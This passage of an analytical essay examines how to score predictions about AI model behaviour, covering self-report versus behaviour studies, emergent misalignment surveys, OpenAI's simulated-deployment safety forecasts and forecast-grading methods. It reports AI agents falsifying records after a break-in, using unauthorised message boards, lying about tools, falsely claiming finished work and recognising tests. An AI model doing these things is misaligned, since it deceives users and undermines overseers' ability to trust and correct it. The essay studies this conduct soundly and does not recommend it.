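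One defence of the questionnaires is that broad traits don't predict particular actions very well in humans either. Correlations in humans rarely exceed about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the specific task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a card game. They then varied the settings and instructions, and checked whether a model that described itself differently across conditions also behaved differently.

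| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people, while the Big Five predicted nothing. But a model that has just answered a questionnaire has those answers in its context during the task, so the agreement may only show that it stays consistent with earlier text. Developers need to predict what a model will do in other conversations. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between self-description and behaviour vanished for sycophancy, and only two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive link overall. Giving the models detailed personas made their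 self-descriptions steadier but did not restore the link.

Oddly, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. That may be so, but the theory deserves credit only if they had settled on the expected direction before seeing the data. A developer could still use the self-reports by treating a stronger stated intention to avoid bias as a sign of more stereotyped answers.

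The second excuse, that the questions were designed for humans, does not apply to Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which used 300 new questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras registered his plan in advance, gave the questions to 25 models 30 times each, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary answers. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.18. Caution is the most telling case because raters agreed most about which models were cautious, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Wordiness was a partial exception at 0.40, but its uncertainty range included zero.

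Neither of the two studies from 2026 found that a model's self-description is a good general guide to its behaviour. Contreras compared models with one another, which is what a company choosing between them needs, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model with itself under different conditions. Contreras had both people and other language models rate the samples. Models' self-descriptions of how helpful and engaged they were correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, so a researcher who used AI judges alone might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. He regards this difference as suggestive, since it rests on 25 models.

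This is a real miss, though there are few failed predictions to count, because researchers who gave personality tests to models mostly didn't write down that a model that scored high on agreeableness would give in to its users. The scores were interesting because they were assumed to indicate how a model would behave, and that assumption failed. The failure doesn't undermine the parts of model psychology that measure behaviour directly, as the early work on sycophancy did. It also counts in the field's favour that people who study models in psychological terms found the fault themselves.

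### Expectations about hidden reasoning

Some AI safety writers may also have made a wrong prediction in 2022, when they expected models to develop encoded reasoning, which is reasoning in text whose real meaning people can't read. Some alignment researchers now say this prediction has held up poorly. They also say that when models learn to cheat during training, the cheating tends to look like an exaggerated human trait, such as extreme agreeableness or a refusal to give up, and seldom looks alien. Others disagree, citing the Bing chatbot and the sycophantic GPT-4o as cases strange enough to be counterexamples.

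In the 2026 Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the agents' goals within days because the records were readable, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the 2022 expectation. But Cotra also reported that the agents had tried to falsify those records. The underlying worry, that people can't rely on what a model writes about its own reasoning, has therefore partly come true in a simpler way. Someone who predicted only that models would hide things from their overseers should get credit for foreseeing the falsified records, but someone who predicted encoded reasoning should not.

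It is also too early to count the prediction of encoded reasoning as definitely wrong. Few of the people who made it gave a date, and a good enough code would look like ordinary prose to anyone reading the model's recorded reasoning.

If the cheating is mostly humanlike, that favours the persona view over its rivals, and model psychologists may want to claim it as a successful prediction. To do so, they would need to show that one of them had predicted it in 2022. Even a researcher who thinks the evidence favours the persona view estimated that it only about doubles the odds of that view being right.

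### Warnings and failures that are hard to count

A warning may fail to come true because someone acted on it. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had been imaginary. Suppose developers acted on 10 of the 32 unrealised warnings in the invented record, and 5 of those would otherwise have come true. Adding those 5 to the 8 that did come true would raise the writer's success rate from 20% to 33% (13 out of 40).

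Unlike with the Y2K repairs, researchers can test whether a precaution prevented a failure by training a second copy of a language model without it and seeing whether that copy misbehaves. This is expensive for the largest models but feasible for small ones. Without such a test, anyone can excuse any unrealised warning by saying that developers listened to it. That claim should at least come with evidence that a developer took the precaution and a reason to think the precaution would work.

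Counting warnings as soon as they are settled favours the forecaster, because a prediction can come true early but can't fail until its deadline. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can mark him wrong before 2043. Or suppose a writer predicted in 2024 that 40 different failures would each happen by the end of 2030, and by late 2026 eight of them have. The writer's settled predictions are then eight right and none wrong. A fair comparison uses only predictions whose deadlines have passed, so it leaves out the eight early hits as well as the other 32.

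A prediction can also be marked as a miss too early. In 2023 one well-known alignment researcher conceded that he had been wrong to expect reinforcement learning on long tasks to dominate the training of AI systems. Reasoning models, which developers train largely in that way, soon made his original expectation look more accurate than his concession.

The worst difficulty is that people mostly find the failures they look for, and they look for the ones someone warned about. This alone could produce all of the invented writer's success. If all 200 behaviours were equally likely to fail, at 20%, testers who checked all 40 that the writer warned of would find 8 failures. If they checked only 60 of the other 160, they would find 12. The remaining 100 would contain another 20 failures that nobody had seen, which the table would wrongly record as "no failure so far". The table would then show the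 same 20% and 7.5% as before, even though the writer had no insight.

Researchers have tested models for sycophancy since 2022, so they have found a great deal of it. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026, about two months before the break-in brought in outside investigators, and anyone counting failures in June would have missed this. Testing a random sample of behaviours that nobody has warned of would show how many unforeseen failures such counts miss, although laboratories have little reason to spend money looking for problems that no one expects.

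Contrived experiments create the opposite error of giving warnings too much credit, because a determined tester can make a small model do almost anything. Some critics of AI safety research argue that if a failure appears in a toy experiment but fades under realistic conditions, it should count against the people who warned of it. That seems right if they predicted the failure would occur in real use, but too harsh if they claimed only that it was possible.

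### The charge of crying wolf

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, the columnist whom Bing had urged to leave his wife, told a panel that AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf. He said that companies keep releasing new systems without the world ending, so people have begun to discount the warnings. His criticism is about AI safety writers' warnings of catastrophe in general, and has little to do with personas or dispositions.

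Defenders reply that critics rarely name a prediction that failed. One defender asked on Twitter for a specific warning of catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many were probably sympathetic. Critics usually cite calls for regulation, but asking for a rule at some level of computing power is different from predicting disaster above it. The same defender conceded some mistakes, such as a policy group's proposal of strict rules, on grounds of existential risk, for a class of models that included some already in public use.

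The defence is largely correct, but if few warnings were specific enough to fail, then few were specific enough to succeed either. A writer who said in 2015 that AI agents "could" escape human control hasn't raised a false alarm since, but by the same standard can't claim the break-in at Hugging Face as a correct prediction. People on both sides tend to read a warning loosely when they want to count the outcome and strictly when they don't.

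Sceptics are also judged unfairly. Alexander imagines that people predict 50 huge advances in AI and only one arrives. Gary Marcus, who doubted them all, would have been right 49 times, but everyone would talk about the one he got wrong. Similarly, newspapers don't report failures that didn't happen, so writers who warn of failures get too much credit for their hits, and writers who reassure get too little for being right most of the time. Counting the times when nothing happened would correct both errors, though a sceptic can be right 90% of the time just by always saying no.

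Warnings can be reasonable even if most of them don't come true. If a failure would cost a company $10 million and a test for it costs $100,000, the test pays for itself whenever the chance of failure is above 1%, provided the test reliably prevents the failure. A writer who warned only of failures with a 2% chance would be wrong about 98 times out of 100 but would still save the company money on average. The company would need to know that the writer had said 2% at the time to distinguish them from someone who raises alarms at random.

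## Predictions recorded before the outcome was known

Records of what people expected at the time are rare for language models, but two are useful here. Before Owain Evans's group announced emergent misalignment, it asked other researchers how surprising such a result would be. In 2026, OpenAI researchers fixed their forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave before they looked at how it had behaved in use. The survey concerns a finding in model psychology, while OpenAI's forecasts of behaviour don't rely on any psychological theory.

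### The survey on emergent misalignment

Evans's group found emergent misalignment by accident. He told Filan that they had been studying whether models can describe their own habits when a model trained to write insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. His colleague Jan Betley wondered whether the model was right, asked it some unrelated questions, and got the answers about Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first, because the training might simply have broken the model.

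Before publishing, the group gave other researchers, including both AI and safety researchers, a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results among other plausible ones. According to Evans's announcement, which thezvi reproduces, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

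Hiding the real results in a list was a good idea. A researcher asked only whether a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler can guess that something like it happened. A list removes most of that hint, and the other entries show whether people call everything surprising.

The survey is good evidence that the result wasn't obvious to most of the people asked. When a Twitter user called Will said the result seemed fairly straightforward, Evans cited the survey, and Will replied that he disagreed with those researchers. Will may have found the result obvious himself, but given the survey he could no longer claim that everyone did.

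Evans's survey is much weaker evidence that nobody foresaw the result. He called it a "little survey" when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, and his descriptions don't give the number of people surveyed or their scores. If one researcher in twenty had expected the result, a survey of 30 people would include none of them about 21% of the time. Even if it included one or two, "researchers were surprised" would still be a fair summary.

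The survey also collected people's own expectations, not the predictions of a particular theory, so it can't settle RogerDearnaley's claim that simulator theory made the result obvious. Testing that claim would have required asking people who use the theory to apply it to the experiment, then comparing their answers with everyone else's.

Later accounts have sometimes overstated the evidence. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) says the responses showed the result to be highly unexpected, which is fair. The supplement to the version published in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, claims more broadly that, to the authors' knowledge, "no one has predicted this type of behavior before". The claim is part of a defense of the word "emergent", which researchers use for abilities that can't be predicted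 by extrapolating from smaller models, but a result that can't be predicted that way can still follow from a theory.

How surprised people are also depends on how much detail they have to predict. A commentator known as Roon said that he wasn't surprised by emergent misalignment itself, because chatbot personas come from the characters in the training text, but that he was surprised by how far it spread from bad code alone. A more informative survey would have shown how much of the result people expected by asking for the probability of several versions of it, from slightly worse behaviour on other tasks to praise of Hitler.

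### Questions fixed in advance

The size of the effect depends on when the researchers chose their test questions. Evans's group found that a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on questions fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on eight questions the group chose because they brought out such answers.

A reader of Turner and colleagues' post argued that the questions chosen in advance showed almost no effect. By the reader's account, the exact figure was 5.7%, against 5.2% for a GPT-4o the group had trained to comply with harmful requests, a well-known kind of fault that is not considered emergent. If so, much of the evidence for something new came from questions the group picked after seeing answers.

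Turner and colleagues partly answered this, although they didn't set out to. They put the same eight questions to models they had trained on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports or risky financial advice. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time. Evans's group had chosen the questions before this training data existed, so it couldn't have picked them to suit the data. The reader objected that bad medical advice is closer to other bad advice than insecure code is, which seems right. The newer experiments show that misalignment spreads between topics, but they don't show that it commonly spreads as far as it did from code in the original experiment.

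### A forecast by Janus

The discussion that thezvi reproduces also includes a prediction from the model psychology side that later results could test. Janus, who admitted to not having read the paper, wrote that the effect would be weaker in a weaker model trained the same way and stronger in a stronger one.

This prediction has held up fairly well. Evans told Filan that the rate on the eight questions rose from 20% in GPT-4o to perhaps 60% in the newer GPT-4.1, though he was quoting from memory. The Nature supplement reports almost no effect in the small GPT-4o-mini and very little in the older GPT-3.5. Turner and colleagues found a weak upward trend with model size across nine other models, and a rate of up to 9% in a model with only a billion parameters.

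Janus deserves a little credit for publicly predicting, before anyone reported the GPT-4.1 result, that the effect would be stronger in more capable models. The credit is limited because the original paper's summary already mentioned that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one other model, and it is natural to expect more capable models to learn more from any training. Janus also thought that the effect in stronger models would have less to do with things that seem obviously good or evil. That part looks doubtful, because GPT-4.1's higher rate came from questions that mostly bring out obvious evil.

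### Forecasting surveys in social science

In 2019, the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt had proposed a more systematic version of the survey. In the Science article "Predict science to improve science", they suggested that researchers should routinely collect predictions of a study's results before anyone knows them. They argued that these predictions would show how far a result departs from what people believed, which makes the result harder to dismiss as obvious. The predictions would also make a study that finds no effect more interesting if experts had expected one, and could help researchers decide which experiments to run.

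Evans's group got the first of these benefits. But it ran the survey because it already had a strange result. If researchers survey their colleagues only after strange results, the field will look worse at prediction than it is, which is selective crediting in reverse. Routine surveys would also cover experiments that turned out as everybody expected, so they would show how often experts are surprised and whether particular people or theories predict better than the rest.

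Failed predictions can also go unnoticed when studies that find no effect aren't published. Suppose another group had trained a model on a different narrow fault in 2024 and found that it otherwise behaved normally. The group might well not have published, and nobody would know whether believers in simulator theory had expected the model to behave badly in other ways.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

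Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, put a similar question to AI models thousands of times. They trained 17 models on 32 sets of examples, some harmless and some containing a particular kind of bad behaviour. Before and after training, they used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 faults, such as sycophancy and deception. Each forecasting model read part of the training data and gave the probability that a certain fault would become clearly more common in a certain trained model. They judged the forecasters on the five most capable trained models and on sets of examples that had not been used to develop the methods.

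Emergent misalignment had been well known for more than a year by then, but leading models were still bad at predicting it. One measure is how often a model gave a higher probability to a case where the fault appeared than to a case where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The models that forecast directly scored between 48% and 65%, and models that predicted their own changes did worse than chance.

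Chen, Lee and colleagues then built a forecaster that scored 80%. An AI model reads the training data and rates how consistently the data pushes towards each fault. A simple formula combines the ratings with how often that fault had appeared in other models and how often the model in question already showed it. The formula relies heavily on the highest rating for any fault, even when it is forecasting a different one. For example, a model's predicted risk of becoming sycophantic depends partly on whether the data would make it deceptive.

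One would expect this if narrow training changes the model's whole character, which is why Chen, Lee and colleagues chose the measure. It is some evidence that the persona view is useful for prediction. But the measure would also work if bad training data had bad effects in general, with no characters involved. The forecasts were also far from perfect. The fault appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew this and always answered 22% would get a Brier score of about 0.17 (lower is better). The new forecaster got 0.134.

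### How OpenAI simulated a release

OpenAI used a much more direct method to make its forecasts. It ran the new model on old conversations and counted what went wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
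2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of these answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each known kind, and have another AI model count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, use the same instructions to count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

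Real conversations have an advantage over tests because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary tests as tests. It gave that label to only about 5% of real conversations and about the same share of simulated ones.

They compared the simulation with two other ways of forecasting. One was a baseline forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", older tests built from messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These tests covered only nine of the 20 categories, all of them kinds of forbidden content.

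The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers. The last column shows which guess did better on the study's own score.

| Category | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Actual rate | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | No change |
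| Help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | No change |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | Simulation |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | Simulation |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | Simulation |
| Other forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
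| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | No change |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | No change |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | No change |
| Falsely claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Simulation |
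| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Simulation |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |

### The three registered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change, and the results didn't support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, because large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed an excellent forecast on lying about tools.

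The statistical test assumes that the two methods are equally good, so that each category could as easily have favoured either one. Across every possible way of swapping the winners, the simulation would look at least as good as it actually did 66% of the time (p = 0.66). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they claim a difference.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the Challenging Prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

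The third prediction was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three of every 100,000 answers. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. This result assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, and anyone who expected no change would have predicted the same. The limit also isn't very strict, since GPT-5.4's reasoning about being tested occurred at a lower rate.

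Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They say that nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. They then found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against the older tests |
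|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts the team made entirely before release didn't clearly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the final result against the older tests shouldn't count as confirmation. One error was a mistyped old rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. They reported the correction although it weakened the case for their own method, and outsiders would have struggled to find the mistake without the registered figures.

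### Why the simulation looked better on large changes

The study's most impressive result is that, among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the older tests. "No change" doesn't predict a direction, so it wasn't part of this comparison.

The 92% in the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* means that the simulation correctly predicted 12 out of 13 changes over three releases, two of which Williams and colleagues analysed in retrospect. The forum version introduces the figure as a result from "our GPT-5.4 study", but for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation correctly predicted all four changes and the older tests predicted two. Three of the older tests' six mistakes overall were about extremism, where they had recorded no unsafe answers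 from any model and so couldn't predict a change.

Thirteen cases is a very small sample, and only eight of them have an earlier change in the same category to compare with. A rule that whatever rose at the last release would fall at the next, and vice versa, would have got seven of those eight right, as many as the simulation did. The rule deserves no credit, because such rules are easy to find once the results are known, but it shows how easily a method could do well on a sample of this size.

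Choosing cases by the size of the change also involves some hindsight, because developers don't know before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16. The simulation also beat a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed a lot, but in only three of the nine others. This result calls for the same caution, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where there was a large change and well where there wasn't.

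The high correlation between forecast and actual rates, 0.91 over the three releases, also does not show much skill at predicting change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table above correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88. Using the old GPT-5.2 rates as the forecasts would have given about 0.87.

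The simulation still contains information that the old rates don't. Lying about tools tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who looked only at the old rate would not have expected the increase. But a developer who trusted the simulation would also have been misled by its forecast for calculator hacking.

### Calculator hacking in hindsight and in advance

Calculator hacking means that the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, down from the old rate of 11.0. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been more accurate, with an error of about a factor of three.

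Williams and colleagues traced the error by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, because neither the model nor the conversations had changed. This one didn't, so most of the largest errors must have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. They suspect the software that generated the answers, and they have since changed it. They calculate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied the real conditions perfectly. That may be true, but they reached this explanation after the forecast had failed, and only new forecasts can show whether the repair works.

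They also write that their audit would have found calculator hacking before it first appeared in real use, with GPT-5.1. They ran this check after they knew the behaviour existed. The audit is automated and the behaviour was fairly common, so they are probably right. But this is a claim about what would have happened, whereas the GPT-5.4 forecast shows what the method produced before anyone on the team knew the outcome.

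Both can be true, because a few examples are enough to discover a behaviour, while estimating its frequency requires an accurate simulation. But the forecast weakens the claim about the audit. If the simulation can show a behaviour at a twentieth of its real rate, a new fault that affects 20 in every 100,000 real answers might appear only once in 100,000 simulated ones, and an audit could easily miss it.

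### What the forecasts leave out

OpenAI chose the categories, made the forecasts and graded the results. Registering the forecasts in advance limits how much the company could adjust afterwards, but outsiders can't check the private conversations. The same AI grader also made the judgements before and after release. If it misses some kind of deception, it will undercount that kind both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

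Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from WildChat, a collection that people had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64% of comparisons. Its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used OpenAI's own recent data. An independent group could register such forecasts before a release, but it would need the company to publish the real rates to check them.

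The forecasts checked against real use cover only single answers in ordinary chats, not agents that work on long tasks, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. A very rare failure, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations, will also probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

None of the forecasts tests a theory in model psychology either. Williams and colleagues could count how often a model lies about its tools without knowing why it does. Someone with a theory of personas could have tested it on the same data by writing down, before the release, which of the 20 rates would rise and why. Lying about tools would have been a good test because the rate changed so much and assuming no change was wrong.

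## How a fair scoring of the record would work

Very little writing on model psychology includes registered forecasts, so scoring it means working from old posts and papers. Nobody seems to have done this systematically, but researchers have done it for intelligence reports about foreign politics, and most of the procedure below is borrowed from them. A few people could apply it to one forum or one author if they divide the work so that whoever judges a claim knows as little as possible about what happened later.

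### Choosing the texts and copying out the claims

The scorers first need a rule for which texts to include, and it mustn't depend on anything that happened after the texts were written. "Every post that the forum had tagged as model psychology by 31 December 2023" is a good rule, but "the most important posts about personas" isn't, since a post may seem important only because of a later failure. Someone who is free to choose the cut-off date can move it to include a favourite author's best post, so it is safer to use the end of a calendar year. Authors edit and delete old posts, so the scorers should use archived copies where they can.

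Two people who haven't seen any list of failures then copy out, in the author's wording, every claim about what a model will do, or would do in an experiment nobody has run. For each claim they record its scope (which models and situations it covers), how confident the author sounded, and any deadline. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, worked this way through 14 political forecasts from two private companies and the US government. They kept even vague claims, such as one that Iran would end up "backing down". Leaving such claims out would have made the documents look more exact than they were.

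Many sentences that sound like predictions are conditional claims or explanations. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, sorted 3,881 judgements by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely") and 25% explained past or current events. They scored only the plain forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala also treated conditional claims separately when they sorted predictions about AI. One example is the claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.

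Scorers of model psychology should keep conditional claims in the record. A researcher can often test such a claim by training the model, whereas an intelligence analyst can't start a war to see what follows. Marks and colleagues claim that a model trained to deny knowing its hidden instructions will lie more in general. This conditional claim is one of the most testable in the field.

Some claims will be impossible to score. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts and could code only 2,013 of them. The share would probably be lower for forum posts, which weren't written for a government that had to act on them. The scorers should publish how many claims they could not score, so that readers can see how much of the writing could have been proved wrong.

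### Listing the failures

Someone who hasn't read the claims should list the failures, using incident databases, companies' own reports and published experiments. A person who started from the claims would look for the failures described in them and miss the rest, so hardly any failure would count as unforeseen.

This list also needs an entry rule, such as including every failure that two independent sources reported between the cut-off date and a fixed end date. The compiler describes each failure in two or three plain sentences, without naming the product.

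### Invented failures as a control

The compiler then adds about as many plausible failures that never happened. A real entry might say that a chatbot threatened users who refused to worship it, and an invented entry might say that a chatbot stopped answering users who had praised a rival product. Graders who don't know which entries are real go through the mixed list and mark any claim they think predicted an entry.

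Yafeh and Heath (2003), in *Nostradamus's Clever 'Clairvoyance'*, ran a similar test on Nostradamus's verses. They took 13 verses that mention war and paired them at random with 13 wars, from the Thirty Years War to Vietnam. On average, 29% of students said that a verse may have predicted the war it was paired with. They then jumbled lines from different verses, which should have destroyed any prophecy, and 34% of a second group said the same, a difference small enough to be chance.

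In another of their experiments, 68% of students thought that a verse about "earthshaking fire" and "two great rocks" might have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001. Of the students asked about the London Blitz instead, 61% thought the verse might have predicted that. The figures were only 12% and 17% for a verse saying that not one inhabitant of the great city would remain, presumably because it was obviously false of both New York and London.

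Matches to random wars show how much credit a verse earns by being vague, and matches to invented failures show the same for forum posts. Suppose graders find a matching claim for 12 of 20 real failures (60%) and 8 of 20 invented ones (40%). Let *s* be the share of real failures that somebody actually foresaw, and assume that vagueness produces matches for the others at the same 40% rate:

0.60 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.40

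This gives *s* = 1/3, so the forum foresaw about seven of the failures instead of 12. Even seven may be too high, because if nobody had foresight and the graders made the same 20 matches, a gap this large in favour of the real failures would arise about one time in six. With 100 failures of each kind and the same percentages, a gap that large would arise less than one time in 200, but scorers may struggle to find 100 well-documented failures.

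The estimate depends on the quality of the invented failures. If they are too bizarre, graders will match few of them to claims, and the real matches will look more impressive than they are. If the inventor has read the claims, the inventions may fit them too well. Scorers can check for these problems by asking outsiders to guess which entries are real, then replacing any inventions that the outsiders spot easily. Scorers who don't trust inventions at all can follow Yafeh and Heath and pair real claims with real failures at random.

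### Incidents that everyone remembers

Disguising the entries works worst for the failures people care about most. Anyone who follows AI will recognise the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, however carefully the compiler words it. Graders should therefore say which entries they recognised, and the scorers should report those separately. If the claims score much better on recognised failures, hindsight is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that more people had warned about the kinds of failure that become famous.

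Graders from outside the field would recognise fewer incidents but misunderstand more of the claims. If a language model's training data ended before an incident, the data can't include reports of it, so an older model may be a better grader than a newer one if it is capable enough to follow the claims. Telling a newer model to ignore information about the incident doesn't work well enough, as the experiments on forecasting questions showed.

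Dividing the work between people helps even when everybody knows what happened. Lehner and colleagues had one group read the documents and judge how likely the author thought each event was. A second group, who never saw the documents, researched whether the events had occurred. They weren't told whether the author had expected them. For claims about AI, the people who extract a claim should also write down what would fulfil it before they see the list of failures. A grader who knows about Copilot's threats then has less freedom to decide that "disturbing behaviour" meant threats.

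Most of Lehner and colleagues' readers worked years after the events, so knowing the outcomes might have influenced them. The researchers compared these readings with others made before the events and found no sign that hindsight had improved the scores. This is mildly reassuring, but the two sets of readings covered different documents from different years, so the comparison could have missed a moderate bias.

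### Reporting how far graders agree

At least two people should grade every claim independently and publish how often they agreed. Mandel and Barnes's two coders agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. Lehner and colleagues' raters agreed 79% of the time on whether an event had happened. If their mistakes were independent, each rater was right about 88% of the time.

Percentages like these can overstate how reliably graders match claims to failures, because most claims are unrelated to most failures. Two graders who each answered "no match" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the claim-failure pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the graders agreed on 90% of the pairs, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on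 a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Graders sometimes disagree because the claims are vague. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier grading of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, pointed out that charitable readers will call a vague prediction basically true and less charitable ones won't, so it helps to publish the whole spread of grades. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers graded 105 statements, presented in random order, on a five-point scale. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on 10%. Counting the weakly true predictions as successes would double his total, but most of his predictions would still be wrong.

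### The Brier score

Once the graders have decided which claims came true, each claim gets a Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the author's probability and *o* is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim came true and 0.49 if it didn't, while a baseline forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81 and 0.01 in the same two cases.

| | The event happens | It doesn't happen |
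|---|---|---|
| Author says 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Baseline says 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The author scores better than the baseline by 0.72 if the event happens and worse by 0.48 if it doesn't. Over many such claims, the author scores better overall if more than 40% come true, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

Under this rule, exaggeration leads to a worse (higher) expected score. An author who believes that a failure has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.25 for claiming 90%.

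Mandel and Barnes's analysts averaged 0.074 over 1,514 forecasts, where always giving the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. The formula can be broken into parts that show where the improvement came from:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The 0.182 measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The 0.016 is a penalty for probabilities that didn't match how often events happened, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. This breakdown would be useful for model psychologists too, because someone who can tell which failures are coming but assigns them the wrong probabilities needs much less help than someone who can't tell.

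Raw scores are a bad way to compare authors who chose their own subjects. An author who gives every claim a 75% chance, and is right 75% of the time, will average about 0.19. Another who says 95%, and is right 95% of the time, will average about 0.05. Both have judged their own uncertainty perfectly, but the second may have chosen safer topics. Lehner and colleagues found the same problem in the political documents they studied, whose authors skipped easy predictions and wrote about difficult ones. A fair comparison therefore uses each author's improvement over a baseline for the same claims.

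### Claims that say "could"

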